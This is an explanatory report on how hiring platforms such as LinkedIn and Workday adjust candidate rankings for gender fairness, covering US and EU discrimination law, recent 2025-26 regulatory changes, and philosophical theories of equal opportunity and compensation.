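LinkedIn's 2018 test counted messages and replies, its trial of People Also Viewed counted contacts, and tests of Meta's ad correction counted views. None of them recorded who got a job. Sühr and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that LinkedIn's test tracked business results and not equity of outcomes.

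Outsiders would struggle to test whether these corrections change who gets hired, because a trial needs many hires. Suppose women are 20% of the people recruiters hire through a platform. Detecting a rise to 25% by the usual statistical standards takes about 1,100 hires with the correction and 1,100 without it. Detecting a rise to 21% takes about 25,500 of each. LinkedIn's 2018 test showed that it has the scale for such a trial, but it would have to wait for recruiters to fill their vacancies.

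A trial that measured hires would also have to deal with interference, as in the People Also Viewed trial. Recruiters who see rebalanced lists may hire women whom recruiters with unadjusted lists would have hired, so the trial would overstate the gain for women as a whole. Comparing whole cities or occupations would reduce this problem but require even more hires.

Careers take longer to follow, but members often update their profiles when they change jobs, so LinkedIn could check whether women hired from rebalanced lists stay and are promoted as often as other hires. Lower promotion rates would be hard to interpret, because the list might have moved weaker candidates up or the employer might have treated the women worse after hiring them.

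## What does the law allow?

No US court appears to have ruled on whether a hiring platform may reorder candidates by gender. Lawyers advising a platform have to reason from rulings on older selection methods, such as written exams, reserved training places and choices between two closely matched applicants.

The main US statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, bans employment discrimination because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It applies to employers, employment agencies and unions. Other federal statutes cover age and disability.

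### Unequal treatment and unequal results

Title VII supports two kinds of claim. One is disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. A judge can ask whether the decision would have been different if the person's sex or race had been different and everything else had stayed the same.

Men and white people can bring this claim too. Some courts used to require extra evidence from them that their employer was unusual in discriminating against a majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a case brought by a heterosexual woman who had lost out to gay colleagues.

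A plaintiff can prove disparate impact without showing that the employer meant to discriminate. The US Supreme Court first recognised this kind of claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A power company in North Carolina required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test for its better jobs, although neither had much to do with the work. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The Court held that a neutral rule with such unequal results is unlawful unless the job calls for it.

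In 1991, Congress wrote the disparate impact claim into Title VII as a sequence of steps. Suppose an employer's search for programmers requires a computer science degree, which 60% of the male applicants and 30% of the female applicants have. A woman excluded by the requirement must show that this particular requirement causes the gap. The employer must then show that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer succeeds, she can win by showing that an alternative, such as a coding exercise, would choose programmers equally well with a smaller gap, and that the employer refuses to use it.

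Withholding gender from hiring software is a defence against a claim of disparate treatment, but not against one of disparate impact, because the software can still reject far more women than men.

The four-fifths rule flags a possible disparate impact when one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, adopted with three other federal bodies in 1978. The rule guides enforcement staff but doesn't decide cases. If an employer selects five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio of the two rates is 60%, which fails the rule, but the gap could easily be due to chance. If it selects 1,000 of 10,000 men and 850 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 85%, which passes, but chance would produce such a gap less than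 one time in a thousand, and a court could treat it as evidence of disparate impact. Platforms handle numbers this large, so passing the rule protects them less than it protects a small firm.

An employer also can't make up for a biased early stage at a later one. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that these promotion rates were no defence to a claim by the Black candidates who had failed the test, because Title VII protects individuals. By the same reasoning, a balanced first page of search results wouldn't excuse a requirement that had wrongly kept capable women out of the candidate pool.

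### How far may an employer go to help a group?

Two older Supreme Court decisions let employers favour a disadvantaged group within limits. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), a company reserved half the places in a new training scheme at its Louisiana plant for Black workers. The local workforce was 39% Black, but under 2% of the plant's skilled craftworkers were. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), a California county promoted Diane Joyce to road dispatcher over Paul Johnson. Both were qualified, but he had scored 75 in the interview and she had scored 73. No woman held any of the agency's 238 skilled craft jobs.

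The Court upheld both decisions. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises the conditions that developed from this line of cases. A plan must address past or present discrimination or an imbalance in a traditionally segregated job. It must be temporary, flexible and narrow, and it can't needlessly harm the people it doesn't favour.

The Court was stricter in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven gave its firefighters an exam for promotion to captain, and 64% of the white candidates passed against 37.5% of the Black candidates, so the Black pass rate was 59% of the white rate. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and firefighters who had done well sued. The Court ruled for them. It held that an employer may take race-conscious action to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis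 in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. New Haven had none, because the exam was related to the job.

In *Ricci*, the Court said that employers may consider, before they use a test, how to design it so that every group gets a fair chance. A vendor that finds men do better on a game and removes it before any applicant plays it is in a stronger legal position than one that changes the results afterwards.

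*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) struck down the way Harvard and the University of North Carolina used race in admissions. The decision did not overrule *Weber* or *Johnson*, because it rests on the Constitution and the statute covering institutions that receive federal money. But Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in a separate opinion that this statute and Title VII use nearly the same words, and many lawyers doubt that today's Court would decide *Weber* the same way.

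### Is a ranking a test?

In 1991 Congress banned scoring tests within ethnic groups, and it worded the ban broadly. When selecting or referring candidates, nobody covered by Title VII may adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The majority in *Ricci* relied on this ban, reasoning that an employer that can't rescore a test by race can't discard it because of race either.

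The psychological games that pymetrics sells are plainly tests. A LinkedIn search is harder to classify, because candidates don't complete any exercise and much of the score estimates whether a person will answer a message. Congress also used the word "tests" in this ban and the broader phrase "employment practice" in the disparate-impact provision passed in the same act, which suggests that it meant something narrower here. But a score computed from someone's record to decide who gets considered serves the same purpose as a test, and the ban covers referring candidates as well as hiring them. If a court accepted that argument, LinkedIn's approach of keeping the scores intact and changing only the order might not avoid the ban, because the order would itself be the test's result.

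### What the federal government has changed

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies*, 2026). The EEOC stopped investigating these cases, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

The legal case for this policy came in June 2026 from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the government on the law. Its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) starts from the premise that nearly every job requirement disadvantages some group more than another. It argues that employers who can be sued over statistical disparities alone will start hiring to avoid those disparities, as New Haven tried to do. The government, it says, would then be pushing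 employers into race discrimination that the Constitution forbids the government itself to practise.

To avoid that result, the Office reads disparate impact as a way of exposing hidden intent to discriminate. It presumes that job requirements are related to the job, and only irrational or arbitrary ones fail. The plaintiff must also prove that an alternative would work equally well, taking its cost into account. On this reading, the computer science degree requirement in the example above would almost certainly be allowed.

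Former leaders of the EEOC published a rebuttal on 1 July. According to Husch Blackwell, they argue that Title VII has since 1964 also covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, regardless of motive, and that the Office relies on Justice Antonin Scalia's solo opinion in *Ricci*. One of them, Charlotte Burrows, chaired the agency until 2025. Her *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) adds that only unjustified impact is unlawful, so an employer with job-related requirements doesn't need to hire by quota. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) warns that the change would make it easier to exclude capable workers.

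Burrows's point answers the claim that the law requires quotas. It doesn't fully answer the claim that the law makes quotas tempting to nervous employers, and New Haven is an example of that. But the Supreme Court ruled against the city under the law as it stood, which the Office concedes in a footnote.

The dispute matters especially for hiring software because a model has no motives. Its maker may not know which signals it relies on, and the employer knows even less. If disparate impact law served only to expose intentional discrimination, an applicant rejected by a screening model that disadvantages women for reasons no one can explain would have very little basis for a lawsuit.

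An opinion of this kind doesn't repeal a statute. It binds the EEOC, which asked for it, but not the courts, and applicants and state agencies can sue as before. The EEOC has nevertheless begun to dismantle its own rules:

- At the end of June 2026 it withdrew its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. From 6 July, employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on those guidelines in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026).
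- In October it sent the White House its plan to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the withdrawal was close. The agency had aimed for a final rule in November and an effective date in January 2027, but no final rule appears to have followed by early December. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, had already removed the guidelines from its own hiring rules in July.
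- On 8 December it voted 2–1 to end the yearly reports in which large employers break down their workforce by race, ethnicity and sex, which it had collected since 1966. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) quotes the chair, Andrea Lucas, who considers the reports constitutionally suspect and says that companies have used the figures to favour some groups. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against, replied: "Erasing data won't erase discrimination."

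Withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines may help employers less than it seems to. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that both the claim and the employer's defence remain in the statute. Employers lose an official method for proving that a test is job-related, which courts had long accepted. The firm advises them to keep their validation records, since a judge may still apply the same standards.

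### When the software maker is the defendant

Title VII doesn't mention software companies, but *Mobley v. Workday* has made it harder for vendors to assume that only their customers will face claims. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023. He says companies using its recruitment software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes.

In 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, refused to treat Workday as an employment agency but allowed the case to continue on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. Under that theory, a company that takes over part of an employer's hiring takes on the legal duties too. Lin reasoned that a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by criteria the employer typed in wouldn't make its maker an agent, but Workday's software allegedly takes part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. In 2025 she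 let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday's software had rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, and hundreds of millions of people might be eligible to join.

Lin ruled again on 22 June 2026. According to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026), she refused to dismiss the claims under California law, although some applicants lived and wanted jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters. She also let a claim proceed that the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

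Workday denies wrongdoing and says that its technology considers only qualifications. But ignoring protected traits doesn't answer a claim about results. The rulings only allow the case to proceed. Nobody has yet proved that the software disadvantaged anyone, and appeals courts in other parts of the country have held that job applicants, unlike employees, can't bring disparate-impact claims over age. The Justice Department's opinion doesn't address age discrimination.

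The agency theory fits some platforms better than others. Recruiter search finds people who haven't applied and leaves the choice to a recruiter, which is quite different from automatically rejecting an applicant. LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant picks candidates itself, so it is closer to what Lin described.

### Four measures under US law

Suppose a court did hold a platform to Title VII. The measures that platforms use or have considered would not fare equally well.

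Calibrating scores separately for women and men, as LinkedIn did for People Also Viewed, is the legal problem most likely to surprise engineers, who see it as a way to make the scores equally accurate. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer had made women pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The average was correct, but the Supreme Court still found the rule unlawful, because Title VII protects individuals and many women don't outlive the average man. A score that falls when a profile changes from female to male has the same flaw, so separate calibration can fit LinkedIn's idea of equal treatment but not the statute's.

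The law is unsettled on whether removing an error that favoured men counts as treating men worse, though the argument that it does not is stronger than the pension fund's was. It is also unsettled whether a panel of suggested profiles is close enough to hiring for Title VII to apply. Measuring accuracy by group without changing anyone's score does not treat anyone differently. The gender-blind fixes that LinkedIn's engineers must try first don't either.

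When a platform reorders a list to match the candidate pool, gender decides some candidates' places in it. Title VII doesn't require this, since it doesn't oblige employers to give preferences because of a statistical imbalance. Whether the law permits it is an open question. *Johnson* offers the closest support, because the county also preferred a qualified woman to a man with a slightly higher score. But the county was following its own plan, based on its own record. A platform applies one rule to every recruiter's search, even for employers that already have plenty of women, with no end date.

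After *Ames*, a man whom the rule moves off the first page can sue on the same terms as a woman. He would have to show that losing his place in the list deprived him of an opportunity. A woman might also have a claim, since DetGreedy's maximum can rank one of the highest-scoring candidates lower because she is a woman. Nothing in *Weber* or *Johnson* justifies that. Dropping the maximum would remove this problem.

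Targets that go beyond the qualified pool are the hardest to defend. In *Johnson*, the Court said that when a job needs special training, the right comparison is with people who have that training, not with the general population. A target of 50% women for a search in which 20% of qualified people are women ignores that comparison. The EEOC's guidelines encouraged employers to take account of discrimination by other people and institutions, which is close to the idea of a historical barrier, but the agency has withdrawn them. The Justice Department's lawyers go further and argue that race-based measures are lawful only to remedy specific instances of past discrimination. *Weber* does show one way to reach past the existing pool, since it concerned places in a training program for people who didn't yet have the skills.

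Nudges are the safest of the four. A recruiter who adds a second location to a search applies the new criteria to everyone, no score depends on gender, and LinkedIn's message appears when either men or women are scarce. The motive remains disputed. The Office of Legal Counsel maintains that even a neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance, and it would extend similar logic to sex, which would put nudges in doubt. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear a case on a similar question, about a Virginia high school's changes to its admissions criteria, so the school's victory in the lower court stands. *Ricci*'s remark about designing fair tests in advance also favours nudges.

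### City and state rules

Several states and cities have written rules for hiring software while the federal government pulls back. An employer that recruits nationally has to satisfy the strictest of these rules.

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that relies heavily on an automated tool to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates the four-fifths rule's ratio for each group, including combinations such as Black women, but the law sets no minimum ratio. The city's guidance also exempts tools that search a bank of profiles for people who haven't applied, as LinkedIn Recruiter does. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had enforced the law poorly.

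Since October 2025, California has expressly applied its employment discrimination law to automated hiring systems. The rules can apply to a vendor that acts as an employer's agent, and they require employers to keep the systems' data for four years. They also make an employer's testing for bias relevant to its defence, which gives employers a reason to test while the federal government is removing another.

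Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, even unintentionally, and has required them to tell workers and applicants when they use AI. The state also bans using ZIP codes as a stand-in for protected groups. Race estimates such as LinkedIn's use ZIP codes this way, but only to measure bias, and it would be odd for a rule against discrimination to prevent that.

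Colorado's rules have changed the most. Its 2024 act would have required makers and users of hiring software to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and that year they moved to replace it with narrower rules based on notice and human review.

### Positive action in Europe

European Union law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination, and an employer can justify the indirect kind by showing a legitimate aim and proportionate means. The Dutch and French rulings against Facebook's job ads were findings of indirect discrimination. The EU more openly supports measures to help disadvantaged groups, known in EU law as positive action, but its Court of Justice has set limits on them that are directly relevant to ranking.

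In *Kalanke* (1995), the court rejected a Bremen rule that gave women automatic priority over equally qualified men wherever women held fewer than half the posts, because the preference was absolute. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar German rule that required officials to consider each candidate and let them choose the man if reasons specific to him tipped the balance in his favor. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that let a university appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

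These cases allow preference only between candidates of equal merit, and even then leave room for individual judgement. If the scores measure qualifications, ranking a woman who scores 0.80 above a man who scores 0.83 looks like the preference in *Abrahamsson*, and DetGreedy has no step at which anyone considers the man's circumstances. If the scores mostly measure who replies to messages, a gap of 0.03 is weak evidence of a difference in merit, and the objection is weaker.

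Another case, *Badeck* (2000), helps the platforms. The court accepted a rule in the German state of Hesse that guaranteed interviews to qualified women where women were underrepresented. Like an interview, a place on a recruiter's first page gives a candidate a chance at a job, not the job itself. But all four cases concerned public employers, and none involved software that applied a preference to thousands of searches a day.

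### What the AI Act adds

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 2024, classifies recruitment as a high-risk use. This category includes systems that filter applications, evaluate candidates or place targeted job ads, so it covers Meta's job ads as well as LinkedIn's rankings. Providers of such systems must manage risks, check their training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

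EU privacy law restricts the use of especially sensitive data, including ethnic origin, religion and health, which can prevent a company from testing whether its model underrates an ethnic minority. The EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process such data when that is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias. Gender and age aren't on the sensitive list, so testing for gender or age bias doesn't require the exception.

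The exception allows a company to use the data for correction, but it does not determine which corrections discrimination law permits. A provider could lawfully learn that its model underrates a minority and still break the law by reordering candidates in the way the court rejected in *Kalanke*.

### Metrics that preserve past bias

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) argue in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* that many popular fairness metrics fit badly with EU discrimination law. They contend that the law aims at substantive equality, which includes removing disadvantages left by past discrimination, and that consistent treatment alone does not satisfy it.

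They classify a metric as bias-preserving if a model that predicted its labels perfectly would always pass, because such a metric takes the labels as the standard of fairness. In the earlier example of biased records, recruiters had contacted twice as many men as women from two equally capable groups. A model that reproduced those contacts would pass both predictive parity and equal opportunity, with "contacted" standing in for "qualified". It would fail demographic parity, which they call bias-transforming, because it would pick men at twice the rate of women.

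Under EU law, a large enough gap in results can establish an initial case of indirect discrimination, which the company can rebut by justifying the gap. Wachter and colleagues argue that showing a model is accurate about data that already contain the bias isn't enough to justify it. For decisions about people, they recommend bias-transforming metrics, particularly one that compares each group's share of the people accepted with its share of those rejected, within sets of people who are alike in relevant ways.

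The argument for demographic parity is strongest when the labels record other people's choices, as clicks and contacts do. When a label records something closer to ability, such as a licence that the job requires, a gap between groups may reflect a real requirement that a court would accept as justification. Demographic parity could then require more than the law does. The way engineers close a gap also matters. Automatically moving women up the list would conflict with *Kalanke*, but training the model on a better label or removing an unnecessary requirement would change the result without giving anyone a preference.

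## Should equal treatment or compensation govern?

Discrimination law limits what a platform may do to a list of candidates, but a lawful list can still be unfair to the people on it. Philosophers discuss this kind of unfairness in terms of equality of opportunity, the principle that the wrong things shouldn't decide who gets ahead. Most people accept the principle but disagree about which things those are. A narrow reading supports treating the 80 men and 20 women in the recruiter's search equally, while broader readings lean towards compensation.

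### Four views of equal opportunity

Formal equality of opportunity is the narrowest view. It requires that posts be open to all applicants, that employers judge applications on merit, and that the best-qualified person get the job, according to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity*. Applied to the 80/20 list, it puts the 20 best-qualified people on the first page, even if all are men.

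Formal equality still requires more of a platform than sorting people by a model's score. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a restaurant owner who has no racial prejudice but whose customers do. A waiter from a minority would bring in less repeat business, so the owner would count that waiter as less qualified. Philosophers call such traits reaction qualifications because they depend on how other people respond. A model that predicts which profiles recruiters will contact measures reaction qualifications. If recruiters in an industry avoid women, an accurate forecast of their contacts ranks women low for the same reason the owner rejects the waiter. Someone who believes only in formal equality can therefore object to scores that pass a test of predictive parity.

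The philosopher John Rawls argued that fair equality of opportunity requires more than open competition. People with the same talent, and the same willingness to use it, should also have "the same prospects of success regardless of their social class of origin". In 1962, Bernard Williams had illustrated the problem with an imaginary society that chooses its warriors by physical strength, where anyone may compete but only the rich eat well enough to win.

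Rawls wrote about class, but Susan Moller Okin and others extended his argument to gender, partly because women do more of the household work. On this view, if girls as talented and determined as the boys had less chance to train, women's 20% share of the list results from unfairness that occurred before the search.

But Rawls also kept the formal requirement that employers choose the best qualified. A woman who would have made a fine engineer but never trained can't do the job today, so his principle gives a platform more reason to offer training and careers advice than to reorder its list. A quota would give up some open competition to make up for unequal chances, and his two requirements conflict on whether to accept that.

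The economist John Roemer holds that only people's effort should affect how well they do, not circumstances such as family wealth. Effort is hard to observe, so Roemer groups people who faced similar circumstances and measures effort by each person's rank within their group. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, illustrate this with gender as the circumstance. Alice and Bob have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. A follower of Rawls would give Alice and Bob the same prospects because their records match. Alice and Ben are each the best educated of their gender, so Roemer would give them the same prospects and might place Bob below Alice.

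In the list of 80 men and 20 women, Roemer's rule ranks the second-best woman equal to the eighth-best man, since each is just inside the top tenth of their group. A page of 20 candidates takes the top fifth of each group, which gives 16 men and four women, the same mix that LinkedIn's reordering aims for.

The 20 women in the pool have already got past any barrier to entering the occupation. Suppose 500 women and 500 men started out, and the 20 most successful women and 80 of the men reached the pool. A page of 20 in proportion to the pool would show 16 men and four women. If the comparison covers everyone who started, the page takes the top 2% of each group, or ten men and ten women. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, take from Roemer the idea that such disagreements are about when in life the playing field should be level, so that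 people answer for their own choices afterwards. In this case, the answer depends on why the other 480 women aren't in the pool. If they preferred other careers, 16 men and four women is fair. If schools or employers put them off, ten of each is closer to fair.

Joseph Fishkin, a US legal scholar, is more concerned with why so much depends on one list. In *The Anti-Bottleneck Principle in Employment Discrimination Law*, Fishkin (2014) imagines a society in which a single test at 18 determines everyone's career. Even if the test is perfectly fair, it is a bottleneck, which people must pass through to reach most opportunities. A bottleneck is severe if it is both strict, meaning that failing it rules a person out, and pervasive, meaning that it affects many jobs. When one employer checks credit records, people with bad credit can work elsewhere, but when most employers do, those people have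 few options left.

Under this principle, a platform would look for requirements that exclude many people across many searches and help applicants meet or bypass them. "Ban the box" laws in the United States are a model. They stop employers from asking about criminal convictions on the first application form, but most let employers consider convictions later. More applicants get past the first screening, but employers' searches take longer. Similarly, a platform could drop a filter that hides people without a current job and still let recruiters consider employment gaps when they read the profiles.

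An employer can open a bottleneck without sorting people by gender, and doing so helps men too. Fishkin points out that most people who benefited from the *Griggs* ruling against diploma requirements were probably white, because two-thirds of white men in North Carolina had no diploma either. In *Boyd v. Ozark Air Lines*, an airline's minimum height for pilots excluded 93% of women and 26% of men, and the court made the airline lower it by several inches. On the 80/20 list, dropping an unnecessary degree requirement might add 40 men and 30 women, raising women's share of the pool from 20% to 29%. The number of jobs stays the same, so some people with degrees lose out to candidates whom the employer now judges to be better.

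### When can a platform trust its measurements?

Choosing between these views requires information about the 20 women that a platform doesn't have. Friedler and colleagues distinguish the quality that matters, such as knowledge of the job, from the record used to estimate it, such as years of experience, and from the resulting decision. Nobody can observe the quality directly, so anyone who ranks people has to make an assumption about how well the record reflects it.

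One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the record is roughly accurate. People with similar records are then similar and should get similar results. The platform ranks the 100 people by their records, so if the most experienced are men, the first page is mostly male. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) explains that predictive parity suits this assumption because it lets results differ between groups as much as the recorded outcomes do.

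The other assumption is "we're all equal", meaning that the quality is distributed the same way in every group. Under this assumption, if men's records look better, the records must be distorted, and the platform should apply demographic parity, which gives 16 men and four women. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) similarly sorts methods for ranked lists by whether they aim at equality of treatment or equality of outcome.

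Friedler and colleagues show that each method does harm when the other assumption is true. If women know the job as well as men but have weaker records, ranking by record reproduces that distortion. If men do know more, selecting at equal rates puts some less able women ahead of more able men. Nobody can tell which is true from the records alone, as the earlier example of biased contact records showed. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) describes the same problem in policing, where arrest records can show a difference between two groups that reoffend equally often.

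"We're all equal" can also be a moral claim. On this reading, the groups do differ now, but for reasons outside their control, such as the quality of their schools, and employers should treat them as if they were equal. The mathematics is the same on both readings, but a good work test could disprove only the factual claim, because the moral claim already assumes that the groups differ.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between a bad measurement and a real disadvantage with applicants for a maths degree. If expensive schools inflate their pupils' grades, the university can set a better test and still choose on merit. If those schools really make their pupils better at maths, a better test would confirm their lead, and only some kind of preference would offset it. A platform that reorders candidates should therefore decide which of the two it is addressing.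 It could measure how much of the gap in candidates' records is real by giving a sample of them a work test marked without names. If the test showed that half of the gap was real, engineers would have grounds to correct the other half, and whether to offset the real half would be a question of compensation.

### What each metric takes people to deserve

Heidari and colleagues link fairness metrics to theories of opportunity by making their assumptions about merit explicit. They define a person's advantage as:

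advantage = what the person gets − what the person deserves

Imperfect predictions give some people more than they deserve and others less. Equality of opportunity then means that equally deserving people have the same chances of gaining or losing in this way, whichever group they belong to. Different metrics follow from different ideas of what people get and deserve. The table includes equalised odds, which is stricter than the equal opportunity metric because it also requires unqualified people to be selected at the same rate in every group.

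| Metric | What people get | What people deserve | Matching theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The model's decision | The same for everyone | Rawls |
| Equalised odds | The model's decision | The recorded outcome | Rawls |
| Predictive parity | The recorded outcome | The model's prediction | Roemer |

On this view, the proof that accurate scores conflict with equal error rates reflects a moral conflict, because the metrics rest on incompatible ideas of what people deserve. Heidari and colleagues also found that using a metric whose assumptions don't hold can badly damage the disadvantaged group's welfare.

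LinkedIn regards predictive parity as equal treatment, but here it matches Roemer's theory, which goes furthest in correcting for circumstances. The match holds only if the prediction reflects what a person deserves and the recorded outcome is the benefit the person receives. Heidari and colleagues give the example of students who are told whether they are likely to pass an oral exam, where the prediction reflects how they have studied and passing is the benefit. In recruiter search, however, the benefit is a place on the page, which depends on the score and not on the recorded reply.

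The link to Roemer is also loose. For a yes-or-no prediction, Heidari and colleagues treat people with the same prediction as equally ranked within their own groups. But in the earlier example of 1,000 men and 600 women, a high score put a man in the top half of the men and a woman in the top sixth of the women. Roemer would not call those ranks equal. A better defence of predictive parity in hiring is the earlier point that it lets recruiters read every score the same way.

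### The case for compensation

The argument for compensation starts from the fact that past injustice helped shape today's qualifications. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman sets out three obligations that this might create for people who had no part in the injustice: to build fairer institutions, to compensate victims, or to respect limits on how they treat victims (Hellman, 2020). She develops the third into the principle that we have a reason not to do something if it would compound an earlier injustice (Hellman, 2021).

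The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm*, a report on one of Hellman's talks, gives the example of a woman who applies for a loan. Her income is low because she is paid less as a woman. The lender didn't set her pay, but refusing the loan because of her low income would add to the harm she has already suffered. Similarly, an employer could dismiss a woman for being pregnant, leaving her out of work for two years. A hiring model that marks down career gaps would then rank her lower because of what that employer did.

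Better data help when injustice has made the data wrong. But injustice can also leave people with fewer skills or less money, and decisions based on accurate data can still compound it (Hellman, 2023). This challenges Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues' claim, central to LinkedIn's framework, that equal AI treatment ensures "we are not compounding an inherent bias in society". If Hellman is right, that is true only of bias that makes the scores inaccurate. Scores can be equally accurate for women and men and still pass on the effects of past exclusion.

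Other reasons can outweigh Hellman's principle, so an airline may turn down an untrained pilot no matter what kept her from training. The principle also applies only to people who suffered an injustice, so it gives no reason to rank a woman higher if she didn't. A platform that followed it would stop marking candidates down for certain career gaps, but wouldn't necessarily set a target for women's share of the results page.

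Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, has a rival account that doesn't depend on anyone's personal history. As *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) summarises it, inequalities tend to follow visible traits such as race, and giving opportunities to the people most likely to succeed deepens those patterns and the stereotypes that go with them. Eidelson finds this objectionable, even if it treats no individual unfairly, because society urgently needs to break up the patterns.

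A platform could act on Eidelson's account more easily than on Hellman's, because Eidelson's requires only group totals and can justify a target. But Eidelson's account is harder to defend to the man whom the target moves down. He can reply that he isn't responsible for the pattern and that society has other ways to break it.

Neutral rules can also keep a whole group in a lower position. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) gives the example of a college that judges all applicants by their grades. If Black children have had worse schools, the college can assess every applicant accurately and still perpetuate racial inequality. Hiring can work the same way. If women are 20% of candidates but get 10% of the jobs, and the next employer asks for experience in those jobs, women's share of its candidates will tend to fall towards 10%.

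US lawyers have long disagreed about the purpose of discrimination law. *Bottlenecks and Antidiscrimination Theory* (2014) describes two camps. Supporters of anticlassification want to stop decision-makers from sorting people by race or sex, while supporters of antisubordination want to stop practices that keep a group in an inferior position. Both camps can explain why segregated schools were unlawful, but they disagree about affirmative action.

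### The case for equal treatment

A man who scores 0.83 but ranks below a woman who scores 0.80 can object that the platform judged him on his gender instead of his record. One reply is that records don't isolate merit. Jain and colleagues quote Fishkin's view that people's abilities build up in layers, through constant interaction with their environment, so nobody can separate what someone earned from what they were given. That weakens the man's claim to deserve the higher place, but he may still be better at the job, and the employer has a legitimate interest in that.

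A stronger reply is that a gap of 0.03 is weak evidence that he is better. A gap between 0.95 and 0.80 is more likely to reflect a real difference, so his objection becomes more serious as the gap widens. This supports preferences between candidates with close scores and counts against preferences that override large gaps, which is roughly the position the EU's Court of Justice has taken.

The man can also say that he didn't create the barriers. The best reply is that he may still have benefited from them. Suppose that without barriers, 80 women would have been in the pool alongside the 80 men. With 20 places for 160 people, each man's average chance of a place would have been one in eight. With only 20 women in the pool and equal selection rates, it is one in five. If the platform gave women ten of the 20 places, the men's average chance would fall back to ten in 80, or one in eight. On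 average, even an equal split would remove only the advantage the men gained from the barriers.

The average doesn't show who loses and who gains. The ten highest-ranked men lose nothing, while the men ranked just below them bear the whole loss. The 20 women who got past the barriers now have a one in two chance, but the 60 women the barriers kept out get nothing. This is a more serious objection than the men's innocence, because most of the compensation goes to people who needed it less. Supporters can answer that more women in an occupation may encourage others to enter it. But training would help the 60 women far more than giving other women places on the first page.

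Gender is also a rough guide to disadvantage. Suppose that 15 of the 20 women and 20 of the 80 men overcame serious obstacles, such as poverty. A preference for women reaches 15 of these 35 people, misses the 20 men, and favours five women who faced no such obstacle. However, gender is an exact guide to some barriers, such as a recruiter's doubt that women can do the job, which affects women from rich and poor families alike.

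For other barriers, the platform can often address the obstacle itself. If it stops marking down career gaps taken to care for relatives, it also helps men who took them. Roemer's method could also use narrower groups, such as those combining gender with parents' education. But the platform would then have to ask members about their childhoods and let the answers affect their rank, which would reward false answers.

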